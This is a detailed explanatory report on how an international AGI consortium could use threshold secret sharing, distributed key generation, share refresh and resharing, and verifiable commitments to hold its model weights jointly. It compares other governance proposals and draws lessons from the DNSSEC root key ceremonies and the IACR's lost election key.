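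The list of all combinations of members that can unlock a secret is its access structure. In 1987 the cryptographers Ito, Saito and Nishizeki proved that secret sharing can realise any access structure, provided that adding a member to a successful group never makes it fail. Their method resembles the cabinet with 462 locks. The dealer finds every group that must fail but would succeed if any other member joined. The dealer makes one number for each of these groups and gives it to everybody outside the group, choosing the numbers so that they all add up to the key. For "the United States and any five others", there are 71 such groups: the eight allies together, and the United States with any four of them. The United States would hold one number and each ally 35.

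The American veto and the nested groups above both follow a more efficient method that Benaloh and Leichter described in 1988. The dealer writes the rule as a formula, then splits the number at each "and" into random parts that add up to it, and gives the same number to both sides of each "or". The dealer uses Shamir's scheme for "any five of eight", and works through the formula until every piece has reached a country. Some rules still need very large shares when there are many members, but even the less efficient method takes only a few kilobytes with nine founders.

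The consortium could therefore encode the full rule from the note's summary, which requires two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. The dealer would split the key into two numbers and share one among the nine founders with a threshold of six. It could divide the other into 800 shares, eight for each percentage point of equity, with a threshold of 534. The United States would get 416 shares and each of the other founders 15, if their stakes are equal. Together, the nine founders would hold 536 shares, just enough to meet the threshold.

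This brings the lock into line with the treaty, but it has two drawbacks. Every country with voting equity would hold key material, so there would be many more holders to protect and supervise, though their key shares would be useless without six founders. The project would also have to replace the key shares each time it sold equity, to match the new balance of votes.

### What key shares cannot express

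A member consents by sending its share. If it abstains, is slow to reply or is in the middle of an election, the effect is the same as a refusal. A treaty can allow a decision to pass unless someone objects within a month, but key shares alone cannot enforce that rule, because a group with enough shares to unlock the model when nobody objects can also unlock it when somebody does.

They also have no deadline, although Intelsat, the organisation that inspired the project, relied on one. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat voted after its foundation in 1964. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so at least some European countries had to agree. But for decisions on budgets,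 contracts, launches and the satellites themselves, the extra 12.5% dropped to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so if they sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

This compromise would be useful to a consortium because it limits a deadlock while still requiring allied support. The members could imitate it by giving an extra key share to a neutral office, with instructions to release it after 60 days. Five founders and the office could then do what normally takes six founders. But the share would also work before the 60 days were up, so the members would have to trust the office to wait.

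Intelsat's members made most of their decisions unanimously and seldom needed the voting rules. This is somewhat reassuring about the risk of deadlock, but their disputes were about satellites and contracts. A quorum for AGI would have to work when the stakes were far higher and the members had much more reason to distrust each other.

### Admission, departure and access in other designs

Three other proposals for developing advanced AI treat membership differently. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single, highly secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls for middle powers to build frontier models together so that they don't depend on the United States or China. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom,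 2025) favors one or more companies in which people and governments around the world can buy shares.

| Design | Who can join | Who gets the technology | Leaving and expulsion | Who keeps the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's project | Nine founders, then governments and companies that buy equity | The project owns the models and decides on deployment | No article in the draft treaty | The founders, in encrypted parts |
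| Intelsat | From 1973, all states in the International Telecommunication Union | Members had free access to inventions and technical data | Not discussed in Forethought's history | Does not apply |
| MAGIC | All states | Members share the benefits, but few people see the advanced research | Chip export controls on members that break the rules | One facility, with no stated rule for dividing them |
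| Middle-power blueprint | Founders, with looser tiers down to research partners | Licences and access, possibly in proportion to contributions | No rule | No rule |
| Open Global Investment | Anyone who can buy shares, perhaps with a limit per country | Customers buy products, and the host can restrict sales | Owners can sell, and the host promises not to force them to | The company, possibly with copies abroad |

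Only Forethought's note proposes joint custody of the weights, and it has no procedure for when a founder leaves. A founder that leaves or is expelled keeps its key share. If five remaining members want to unlock the weights and can't find a sixth, they could turn to the country they had expelled. The threshold also stays at six when the membership shrinks. If two founders leave, two-thirds of the remaining seven is five countries, but unlocking the weights still takes six shares. If four leave and refuse to help, the other five can never unlock them. The members would have to replace the shares before or soon after any departure, while enough of them were still cooperating.

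Intelsat could give its members free access to technical information because a member that left with a full set of drawings still needed a satellite and a rocket to launch it, and the American government had a monopoly on launchers. A member that leaves with a model's weights needs only computers to use them, so a consortium that copies Intelsat's rule has to decide whether it covers the weights.

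Intelsat's voting rules also changed after nine years. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and transferred management of the system from an American company to Intelsat itself. The United States had expected this, and had accepted less influence later in return for control of the early decisions. Forethought's draft treaty is also provisional, and permanent terms would replace it no later than five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. The members could therefore be renegotiating the quorum after the model it protects has been built. Whoever had a veto under the old key shares could refuse to help replace them.

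MAGIC would be open to every country, because the worldwide ban on other advanced AI projects that Hausenloy and colleagues propose requires it. If all 193 members of the United Nations joined and each held one key share, a two-thirds rule would require 129 governments to unlock the weights. No one could assemble that quorum for routine work. Under the proposal, participation in the ban would be broad, but MAGIC would restrict access to the advanced research and check results before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries. The facility would be in a geopolitically neutral place, which avoids a powerful host like the one in Forethought's plan. But the arrangement would then depend on who controls the facility, and a small group of key holders might be a useful check on its managers.

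The blueprint for middle powers by Abecassis and colleagues responds to a different worry, that the United States or China could restrict or cut off access to the AI systems on which other countries rely. One of the main benefits it promises is guaranteed access. Requiring a quorum for every use would undermine that guarantee, because a blocking minority could cut off the other members. Abecassis and colleagues argue that members with different strategic interests would find it harder to withhold the technology than a single state would. But if many members had to consent to each use, the same differences would make the model harder to unlock. They also want quick decisions without long searches for consensus. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly, and a quorum would offer much protection only if the models were run centrally.

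A plain threshold would still suit this partnership better than it would suit Forethought's, because no middle power would own half of this one or host half of its computers. Equal key shares would therefore match the members' stakes fairly well, and no member would have an obvious claim to a veto.

Bostrom relies on share ownership. The company he proposes could issue several classes of shares, with, say, one, ten or a thousand votes each, and limit the most powerful classes to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. He suggests a possible ceiling of 20% for any one country. Wealthy and influential people in many countries, including the host, would then lose money if a government seized the company. Shareholders can leave easily by selling their shares, and they have no key to return.

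He also suggests that the company could keep some assets abroad, including model weights, so that the host could not seize everything. This protects the other countries' access, but the host could still use the copy on its own territory, which secret sharing is meant to prevent. The two measures could be combined if the founders could unlock their encrypted copies without the host, since they store those copies at home, where the host could not seize them.

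### A consortium that shares its weights openly

The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* has begun to train models across national borders on almost the opposite principle. The Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, wants the partners to train a common model without handing over their data. Each partner trains the model on its own computers and sends the changes in the weights to the others or to a central team, which merges them into an improved model and sends it back. Every partner can also build its own version and keep full control of it.

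Project Tapestry was founded out of a fear of exclusion. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, on a meeting in Paris in May 2026, describes a principle called anti-capture, under which no partner can contribute and then lose access because another has changed its strategy. Giving every partner the weights achieves this directly, because a partner that leaves can keep what it has and nobody can block the others by withholding a key. Tapestry's partners want to be sure they can leave with the model, which Forethought's founders want to prevent.

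Tapestry completed its first technical milestone on 1 September 2026. Two trials ran across four sites in India, Australia and the United States. According to the AI Alliance, the sites exchanged only weights and kept all training data local. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026) reports that in one trial BharatGen, a government-backed Indian AI project, trained a model jointly with Monash University in Australia.

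The AI Alliance also reported problems. When the sites merged their weights half as often, with the same total training, the result was about a third worse. The Indian site, which had more computing power and a better network than the Australian one, finished training on its data first and took in only a couple of updates from its partner. When a site lost its connection, the others continued with the latest version they had.

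These trials were far from frontier scale. The project planned to build a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to attempt a frontier-scale one no earlier than the summer of 2027, if it could find the computers, data and money. The results are still relevant to a consortium that wants to keep its weights locked, because training of this kind works best when the sites exchange weights often, and no quorum of governments could approve every exchange. The gap between the Indian and Australian sites also suggests that partners with equal rights may not benefit equally if some have more computing power.

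According to the AI Alliance, Tapestry will have a board with representatives of the major contributors. Its designers have discussed ways to review each partner's changes and undo harmful ones. That gives the board influence over the common model but not over the copies that partners already have. A project that expects its model to be dangerous if the wrong people obtained it needs a way to let members use the weights without giving them copies.

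## Creating, storing and replacing the keys

In Shamir's scheme, the dealer knows the whole key before splitting it. A dealer who keeps a copy can decrypt the weights without asking the members, and so can anyone who steals that copy by breaking into the dealer's computer. Forethought's note doesn't specify who the dealer would be, but it proposes that the project hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. If one of these companies also encrypted the weights, its staff could keep a copy of the whole key without the founders knowing.

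### Making a key that nobody knows

*Threshold Modes in Elliptic Curves* (2023), a draft internet standard, describes the same weakness in ordinary computing, where a device that generates keys for other devices is a single point of failure.

One remedy is to make the dealer a machine that every member trusts. In *Computer Systems Established, Maintained, and Trusted by Mutually Suspicious Groups*, Chaum (1982) proposed that organisations that distrust one another could inspect a small hardware vault together and then seal it. The vault would erase its contents if anyone tried to open it, and a group of trustees could restore the vault afterwards. The founders could generate and split the key in such a vault, but each founder would need to be confident that its own inspectors had found every hidden way to extract the key.

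Distributed key generation does without a dealer. Each member draws a random number and deals shares of it to everyone, including itself. The key is the sum of these numbers, but nobody calculates it. Here is an example with three members, a threshold of two and arithmetic modulo 97:

| | Polynomial | Value for member 1 | Value for member 2 | Value for member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 draws | 20 + 5x | 25 | 30 | 35 |
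| Member 2 draws | 61 + 9x | 70 | 79 | 88 |
| Member 3 draws | 58 + 30x | 88 | 21 | 51 |
| Sum | 42 + 44x | 86 | 33 | 77 |

Each member adds up the values it has received, and the total is its share. The key is 42, but no member can work that out alone, because each knows only its own polynomial and one value of each of the others. Any two members can find the key by combining their shares. Members 1 and 2, whose shares are 86 and 33, calculate 2(86) - 33 = 139, which leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 97.

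A computer can't encrypt a file with a key that nobody knows, so the consortium also needs public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the matching private key opens it. The members jointly generate a private key x and publish gˣ, where g is a fixed public number and the arithmetic is modulo a very large prime. As far as anyone knows, working back from gˣ to x would take today's computers impossibly long. The computer that encrypts the model then does the following:

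1. It makes a fresh weight key and encrypts the file with it.
2. It draws a random number r and multiplies the weight key by gˣʳ, which it can calculate from the published gˣ. This hides the weight key.
3. It stores the hidden weight key and gʳ next to the encrypted file, then erases r and the weight key.

To unlock the model, each of six members raises gʳ to the power of its share. The same interpolation as before, carried out in the exponents, combines these results into gˣʳ. Dividing the encrypted weight key by gˣʳ then recovers the weight key. Nobody reconstructs x, so the members can reuse their shares for later versions of the model, each of which has its own weight key.

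The encrypting computer still holds the weight key briefly, but its operator would gain little by keeping the key, because the computer also holds the readable weights, which are worth more. Distributed generation protects the members' long-term key but can't stop a contractor from copying the weights before encrypting them.

### Storing the shares

A member can keep its share in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that calculates with a key without revealing it. In the public-key design, the module can raise gʳ to the power of the share and output only the result, so even its operator never needs to see the share. This protects the share from thieves and disloyal staff. A government that owns the module could probably extract its own share with enough effort, but that share is useless without five others.

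Devices fail, so each member also needs a backup, but every backup could itself be stolen. A member could keep an encrypted spare in another city and divide the key to the spare among several of its own officials. It would also help if the members bought different makes of module, because a single flaw in a make they all used could expose six shares at once.

### The ceremonies for the internet's root key

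The internet already depends on a key that no one person can use. DNSSEC uses digital signatures to let a computer check that the answer to an address lookup is genuine. The signatures form a chain that begins with this key, the root key signing key. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), part of the non-profit ICANN, keeps it in hardware security modules. IANA usually brings people together four times a year to sign the working keys for a three-month period, according to its *Key Signing Ceremonies*.

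BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* reports from the current practice statement that activating the DNSSEC root key normally requires three of seven Crypto Officers. The officers are trusted members of the internet community. Each brings a physical key that opens a safe-deposit box holding credentials for the ceremony, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*. Restoring certain master material after a disaster requires five of another seven people, the Recovery Key Share Holders. The lower threshold suits the officers because they have to travel regularly and their credentials are useful only with the guarded equipment.

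IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) assigns different people to run the ceremony, control the safes and act as witnesses. A month or two before the ceremony, an outside company, Verisign, which maintains the root zone, prepares a file of the keys it wants signed and sends it to IANA securely, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). Auditors attend, and IANA publishes the scripts, logs and photographs. But ceremonies do not always follow the script. A Crypto Officer writing for LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, described the April 2025 ceremony as the first without exceptions in the officer's two years in the role.

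A consortium could adopt much of this. A request to unlock the weights would state the model version, the purpose, the machine and the end date. Each custodian would check the requester's signature and confirm through a separate channel that its own government had approved the request. The custodian would also reject any request number it had seen before, so nobody could reuse an old approval. If every member kept its own signed log, the host couldn't rewrite the record. The logs would show who had released a share and for what stated purpose, but not what the host did with the weights afterwards.

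IANA has also just replaced the root key. ICANN explains that an upgrade to new hardware security modules required a new key, which IANA generated in April 2024. IANA added the key to the root zone on 11 January 2025 so that computers around the world could add it to their trusted keys before it came into use. By July 2026, more than 95% of the systems that report on this had done so. IANA switched to the new key on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

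A signing key is much easier to replace than a decryption key. Once ICANN revokes the old root key, computers that follow the rules will stop accepting signatures made with it. A consortium can't revoke a decryption key in this way, because the old key will still open the encrypted files that people have already saved.

The root key is also less divided than Forethought's founders would want theirs to be. One organisation keeps the complete key in its devices, and the Crypto Officers only help to activate those devices. In 2008, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration considered an arrangement, set out in *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, in which several independent root key operators would each have held a share of the key itself.

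### When shares are missing

Suppose each of the nine founders has a 95% chance of responding to a request, independently of the others. The chance that all nine respond is 0.95⁹, or about 63%. A 6-of-9 rule fails only if at least four founders fail to respond, which is far less likely than at least one failing to respond.

| Rule | Works | Fails about once in |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 63.0% | 3 attempts |
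| 8 of 9 | 92.9% | 14 attempts |
| 7 of 9 | 99.2% | 120 attempts |
| 6 of 9 | 99.94% | 1,560 attempts |
| 5 of 9 | 99.997% | 30,000 attempts |
| The US and any five others | 95.0% | 20 attempts |

The last row is the American veto. It is little more reliable than the United States itself, however many allies respond.

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) lost the result of an election for three directors and four officers because decrypting it required all three trustees and one had lost his key. The election used Helios, a voting system that encrypts the ballots. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the IACR's announcement that the trustee had irretrievably lost his private key, "an honest but unfortunate human mistake", and that nobody could recover the final tally. Each Helios trustee makes a separate key pair, as heise online's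 *WTF* explains. This is like distributed key generation without the step in which members deal shares of their numbers to each other, so the other two trustees had nothing from which to rebuild the lost key.

The IACR voided the election and reran it from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates. NDTV's *World's Top Crypto Experts Lose 'Key' To Their Own Election* reports that the trustee, Moti Yung, resigned and that the association lowered the requirement to two keys out of three. The association also promised the trustees a clear written procedure, according to a BBC report reprinted by SoylentNews. If each trustee is 95% reliable, the new threshold cuts the chance of failure from 14% to 0.7%. But any two trustees can now collude to read individual votes, which the old rule was meant to prevent.

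Specialists in cryptography made this mistake, and a consortium's custodians might know much less about what they were holding. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) observe that human trustees in elections rarely have a clear understanding of their responsibilities. An election can be repeated if its key is lost, but a consortium that lost its key would have to train the model again unless someone had another usable copy of the weights.

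The figures in the table are too optimistic for governments, because governments don't refuse independently. If four allies always take the same position and approve 95% of requests, the other five founders can't unlock the model when the four refuse. The 6-of-9 rule then fails about once in 20 attempts instead of once in 1,560. A trade dispute with Washington or a shared worry about the model's safety could easily produce such a bloc. Refusals also depend on the request. The allies might approve a hundred routine tests and then all object to a military use, so a good record on ordinary requests is weak evidence of how the founders would decide in a crisis.

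### Refreshing the shares

A thief has as long as the key is in use to collect six shares. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995), by Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, proposes shortening that time by regularly replacing the shares without changing the secret. In its example, a secret has to last five years, but if the holders replace their shares every week, the thief has only one week to break into enough places.

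The method adds a random polynomial whose constant term is zero. In the earlier example with a threshold of three, the secret was 42 and the first three members held 64, 96 and 41. The members add the values of 8x + 3x², which are 11, 28 and 51:

- Member 1's share changes from 64 to 75.
- Member 2's share changes from 96 to 124, which leaves 27.
- Member 3's share changes from 41 to 92.

The new shares still give 3(75) - 3(27) + 92 = 236, which leaves 42 after subtracting 97 twice. The added polynomial is zero at x = 0, so it changes every share but not the secret. A thief who stole 64 and 96 before the refresh and 92 after it would get the wrong secret, 3(64) - 3(96) + 92 = -4, or 93 after adding 97, and the three stolen numbers fit every possible secret equally well.

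Under the protocol, every member draws a polynomial, because letting one member choose it would put too much trust in that member. Each member sends the others their values, adds up all the values it receives, and then erases its old share and its intermediate calculations. A dishonest member could ruin the key by using a polynomial with a constant term other than zero, so in the full protocol the members check each other's values.

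Members can also restore a share that one of them has lost. If the others sent that member their own shares, it would learn the key, so they first disguise the shares by adding values of random polynomials that are zero at that member's position. The member can calculate its own share from the disguised shares, but nothing else. This method couldn't have saved the IACR election, because it needs enough surviving shares to meet the threshold.

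Restoring lost shares greatly reduces the risk of losing the key. Suppose each founder has a 1% chance each year of losing its share for good. Over ten years, the chance that a 6-of-9 consortium loses at least four shares, and with them the key, is about 0.7%. If the founders restore missing shares once a year, the chance falls to roughly one in 80,000.

Members have to take their shares out of storage for each refresh, and an attacker who is inside a member's system during a refresh counts as having compromised both the old share and the new one. The protocol by Herzberg and colleagues also assumes that an attacker controls fewer than half of the members at any time, and it sets the threshold one higher than the maximum number of members the attacker may control. For nine members, that allows a threshold of five at most. Under a 6-of-9 rule, five corrupt founders couldn't read the key, but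 they could stop the other four from recovering it. *Brief Announcement* (Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2016) addresses the case of a dishonest majority.

A consortium with an American veto or nested groups would need a version of the protocol that supports those rules. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel extend proactive sharing to general access structures. They also find attacks on existing schemes and propose repairs, which is a good reason for a consortium not to improvise its own version.

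### Members who join or leave

Resharing moves the same key to a new group, possibly with a new threshold. Each participating old member splits its share among the new group, and each new member combines the pieces it receives into a new share. Enough old members must participate to meet the old threshold.

Suppose the three members with shares 64, 96 and 41 want to hand over to four new members, any two of whom can recover the key. The old members draw the lines 64 + 10x, 96 + 4x and 41 + 7x. New member 1 receives 74, 100 and 48, and combines them with the old group's multipliers to get 3(74) - 3(100) + 48 = -30, or 67 modulo 97. New member 2 receives 84, 104 and 55 and calculates -5, or 92. Together, these two new members get 2(67) - 92 = 42, the same key as before, which nobody reconstructed during the handover.

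If two of the nine founders left, six of the old shares would be enough to set up a 5-of-7 rule for the rest. The departing founders wouldn't have to cooperate if six of the remaining seven did. Admitting a new member works the same way.

An expelled founder can't combine its old share with a new one from a friendly government, but the old shares still work with each other. If five of the remaining founders secretly kept theirs, they and the expelled founder have the six needed to recover the key, even though the new rule gives the expelled founder no say. Over time, six founders that left in different years could unlock the weights without any current member's help, if each had kept its share from the founding.

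Erasing old shares is therefore essential, but no member can prove it has done so. Herzberg and colleagues designed their protocol for honest holders who suffer break-ins and want to erase their old shares, whereas a government that expects to fall out with its partners has a reason to keep them.

### Retiring a key

After an expulsion, the consortium should generate a new key for all future versions of the model. Resharing isn't enough, because it leaves the private key x unchanged. Six old shares would still open every version locked with the matching public key, even those made after the expulsion. With a new x, the old shares open only the old versions.

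The consortium needs to re-encrypt the existing weights if someone may have learned their key, or if enough old shares to rebuild it may survive outside the current quorum. Decrypting the file first would put readable weights on a computer again. The consortium can instead encrypt the encrypted file again, with a second key that it divides among the current members only. Anyone who steals the new file then needs both keys to read the weights.

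Re-encryption does not protect copies of the old file. If every founder received a full encrypted copy, the expelled one still has it and can open it with the old key. Dispersing the file into fragments doesn't stop the six governments with old shares either, because they could also have kept six old fragments, which are enough to rebuild the file. Re-encryption mainly protects against someone who has the old key but has not yet obtained the file.

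Under a 6-of-9 rule, four founders can permanently destroy a key by erasing every copy of their shares, because the other five can't recover it even if they all lie about erasing theirs. Erasing the shares doesn't destroy the key, though, if the host kept a copy from an earlier unlocking.

Retained copies must also withstand advances in codebreaking. In November 2026, rumours spread that AI companies had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA, a widely used public-key system. Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026) reported that no company had confirmed this and there was no evidence of a breakthrough. In a less dramatic but better established case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found a stronger attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and HAWK's designers later withdrew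 the scheme, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026).

If public-key encryption is broken, anyone with the encrypted file and the encrypted weight key could bypass the quorum and recover that key without any shares. If the members had sent their refresh values over the internet under the broken system, someone who had recorded the messages could also convert new shares back into old ones and combine them with other old shares. A dealer who splits the weight key directly and delivers the shares by hand avoids both problems, but the members then have to rely on a dealer. The founders could instead encrypt the weight key under two unrelated public-key systems at once, so that an attacker has to break both. They would have to do this from the start, because they can't add the second layer to copies that someone has already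 taken.

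## Checking that the shares are valid and open the right model

Each member receives a key share and a fragment of the encrypted file. Both look like random numbers, so the member can't tell whether they are genuine. A dealer could hand out shares that don't fit together, share the key to a different file, or encrypt an old model instead of the new one. If nobody checks, the members will find out only when they try to unlock the model, perhaps years later and during a dispute.

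A careful member would want to know five things:

- Is my share consistent with the others?
- Does the shared key open this encrypted file?
- Does the file contain the model we agreed on?
- Do the other members still hold their parts?
- When the host runs a model for us, is it the one in custody?

### Is my share consistent with the others?

The members could check their shares by combining them, but that would reveal the key. Chor, Goldwasser, Micali and Awerbuch introduced verifiable secret sharing in 1985 to avoid this problem, and Paul Feldman published a simple version in 1987. Feldman's dealer splits the secret with Shamir's polynomial as before, but also publishes a commitment to each coefficient. A commitment is a published value that binds its maker to some data and lets others check the data later. Feldman's commitment is a fixed number g raised to the power of the coefficient.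 As with gˣ in the public-key design, recovering the coefficient is impractical when the numbers are large.

Take a threshold of two, with g = 2 and all powers calculated modulo 23. Since 2¹¹ = 2,048 leaves a remainder of 1, the powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps, so the dealer calculates the shares modulo 11. The secret is 7 and the polynomial is f(x) = 7 + 3x. The dealer publishes two commitments:

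- 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13
- 2³ = 8

Member 4 privately receives f(4) = 7 + 12 = 19, which leaves 8 modulo 11. Adding exponents is the same as multiplying powers, so if the share really is 7 + 3 × 4, then 2 raised to the share must equal 2⁷ × (2³)⁴. The member can calculate the left side from its share and the right side from the commitments:

2⁸ = 256, which leaves 3

13 × 8⁴ = 53,248, which also leaves 3

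If the dealer had sent 9 instead of 8, the left side would have been 6, and the member would have known the share was invalid.

A 6-of-9 rule needs six commitments, one for each coefficient of the polynomial. Members whose shares pass the check against the same six commitments hold points on the same polynomial, so any six of them will recover the same secret. The members have to compare their lists of commitments, because a dishonest dealer could send different ones to different members.

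The same check protects the procedures for making and replacing keys. In distributed key generation, every member acts as a dealer and so publishes commitments. In a refresh, the first commitment to each added polynomial must be g⁰, which is 1, and the other members can see immediately if it isn't.

Feldman's commitments weaken the secrecy of the shares a little. In the example, anyone can list the eleven powers of 2 and find that 13 is 2⁷, so the secret is 7. The numbers used in practice are far too large for that, but the key is no longer protected against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The public-key design loses no secrecy this way, because the first commitment is gˣ, the public key that the members publish anyway. The loss matters more if a dealer splits the weight key directly.

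Torben Pedersen's 1991 variant hides the secret completely. The dealer draws a second random polynomial, say 4 + 2x, and uses a second base, here 3. The commitments become 2⁷ × 3⁴, which leaves 18, and 2³ × 3², which leaves 3. Member 4 receives its share, 8, and the second polynomial's value at 4, which is 12, or 1 modulo 11. It checks that 2⁸ × 3¹ and 18 × 3⁴ leave the same remainder, which is 9. The commitment 18 reveals nothing about the secret, because every possible secret fits it with some constant term in the second polynomial. For example, 2¹ × 3² is also 18, so the secret could be 1.

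A dealer who knew which power of 2 equals 3 could use this freedom to hand out inconsistent shares, so the members must choose the second base in a way that keeps anyone from knowing that power. This trade-off seems good for a secret that has to last for decades. Someone who finds a way to compute such powers twenty years from now still couldn't read the key from old Pedersen commitments, whereas a dealer would need that method on the day of the dealing to cheat.

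Under either scheme, if South Korea complains that its share is false, the other founders can't tell whether South Korea or the dealer is lying. The dealer can publish the share to show that it is valid, but then everyone has it. Publicly verifiable secret sharing, which Markus Stadler introduced in 1996, avoids this problem. The dealer encrypts each share with its recipient's public key and publishes the result, together with a proof that the encrypted share matches the commitments. Anyone, including countries that hold no share, can then check all nine. But anyone who later breaks that encryption can rebuild the key from the published shares.

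### Does the shared key open this file?

A dealer could encrypt the file with one key and distribute shares of a different one. Every share would pass the checks above, but the members could not open the file.

The nine founders first have to agree on which file they mean. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. To build a hash tree, a computer cuts the file into blocks and fingerprints each one, then repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs and fingerprints each pair until only one is left, the root. With one-megabyte blocks, a two-terabyte file has two million blocks and its tree has 21 levels. Someone who has only the 32-byte root can check any block using 21 other fingerprints, which total 672 bytes.

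If the members hold fragments, the dealer publishes a root for each one, and the members can then check that the fragments belong together. Any six fragments determine the other three, so the members choose positions at random, reveal what each fragment contains there and check whether all nine numbers fit one polynomial of the right degree. If 1% of the positions are wrong, a sample of 459 will include at least one wrong position with 99% probability. The sample reveals very little of the encrypted file.

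The most direct way to test the key is for six members to take part in an unlocking. The machine decrypts the file and compares the result with the weights the founders meant to store. The comparison is necessary because some widely used forms of encryption let a dishonest encryptor build a file that opens without an error under two different keys, with different contents under each.

This test is best run on the computer that encrypted the file, before that computer erases anything. It already has the readable weights and the weight key, so its operator learns nothing new from a successful test. However, the members need inspectors who control the machine, because an operator could otherwise fake the result. A later test on another computer would create another readable copy of the weights, with all the risks of a real unlocking.

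The public-key design also lets the members rehearse once a year by encrypting a worthless file with the same public key and unlocking it together. A rehearsal shows that the shares still match the public key and that the custodians know what to do, but it can't show that the real file was encrypted correctly.

Verifiable encryption allows checking without decryption. The encrypting computer attaches a proof that the hidden message meets some public condition. Proving that the hidden weight key has a particular fingerprint takes little computation, because the key is only 32 bytes long. Proving that this key decrypts a two-terabyte file into particular weights takes much more, because the proof has to cover every block. The proof would also have to be zero-knowledge, meaning that it convinces the checker of a statement without revealing anything else.

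Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that proving one step of a common hash function takes 2.8 millionths of a second on a single graphics processor. Each step covers 64 bytes, so hashing two terabytes takes about 31 billion steps, which would take about a day to prove. Proving the encryption as well might take a few days, though a data centre could divide the work among many processors. This rough estimate leaves out some proving work that Solberg has not yet measured, and the prototype's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Still, the expense looks small for a frontier project. Building such a proof system and coming to trust it would be harder.

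### Does the file contain the agreed model?

The founders can define the agreed model by its fingerprint, which is the root of a hash tree. The machine that runs their acceptance tests builds the tree from the unencrypted weights, and the founders sign the root. Any machine that later decrypts the file can recalculate the root, which takes about half an hour at a gigabyte per second. If the result matches the signed root, the file contains exactly the weights that the founders tested.

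However, the wrong model can have a matching root. A contractor that trained two models and submitted the weaker one for testing would get a valid root for that one. A model with a matching root could also have a flaw that the tests missed. Reuel and colleagues list verifying a model's properties as an open problem, along with proof of learning, which would link a set of weights to the training that produced it.

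The roots also stop matching if a single weight changes, and operators often change all the weights on purpose, rounding them to fewer digits so that the model costs less to run. The founders would therefore need to agree on a conversion program that always gives the same result, and to sign the root of the converted file too. Solberg takes this approach with public models, using a fixed program to turn the original weights into whole numbers. Anyone with the original weights can repeat the conversion.

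Zero-knowledge proofs about a model usually need a commitment that is more elaborate than a plain root and takes longer to make. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), committing to models of up to 13 billion parameters took between 124 and 142 seconds per billion parameters. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would take about a day and a half. FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, is much faster. It committed to a 400-billion-parameter model in about 39 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The two systems use different methods and commit to weights of different precision, but both delays are short compared with the months it takes to train a frontier model.

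A commitment may support only a limited number of uses. One FlashProve commitment covers about 16 million requests, after which the operator has to make a new one. Each of Solberg's proofs reveals a few numbers calculated from the weights, and Solberg estimates that a client could work out the whole model from about 19,000 proofs. A consortium that used these proofs to reassure its members would gradually reveal the weights to them, so Solberg recommends the current version only for models whose weights are already public.

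### Do the other members still hold their parts?

The founders can restore a lost key share only while six others survive, so they need to hear about losses early.

A member can prove that it has its share without revealing it. In the Feldman example, everyone can calculate from the commitments that 2 raised to member 4's share leaves 3. The member now shows that it knows the exponent:

1. It draws a random number, say 5, and announces 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9.
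2. The others reply with a random challenge, say 2.
3. The member multiplies its share by the challenge and adds its random number. That gives 2 × 8 + 5 = 21, or 10 modulo 11, and it announces the 10.
4. The others check that 2¹⁰ and 9 × 3² leave the same remainder, which is 12.

The random number hides the share, so the answer doesn't reveal it. A member that had lost its share could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance, and real challenges come from a range far too large for that. Claus Schnorr invented the method, and a hardware security module could run it every month without releasing the share. During a real unlocking, a closely related proof shows that a member raised gʳ to the power of its true share, so the others can identify anyone who sabotages the unlocking.

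Fragments need a different audit because they are too big to send back and forth. The other members name random blocks, and the member holding the fragment returns them with the fingerprints that link them to the published root. As before, checking 459 blocks will expose a loss of 1% with 99% probability. If the blocks are four kilobytes each, the response is about two megabytes for a fragment of 333 gigabytes. A member can make small losses harmless by adding redundancy to its fragment. If it can rebuild the fragment from any 90% of the blocks, the audit only has to catch losses of more than 10%, and checking 44 blocks is enough. Cryptographers have developed such audits since 2007 under the names "provable data possession" and "proofs of retrievability".

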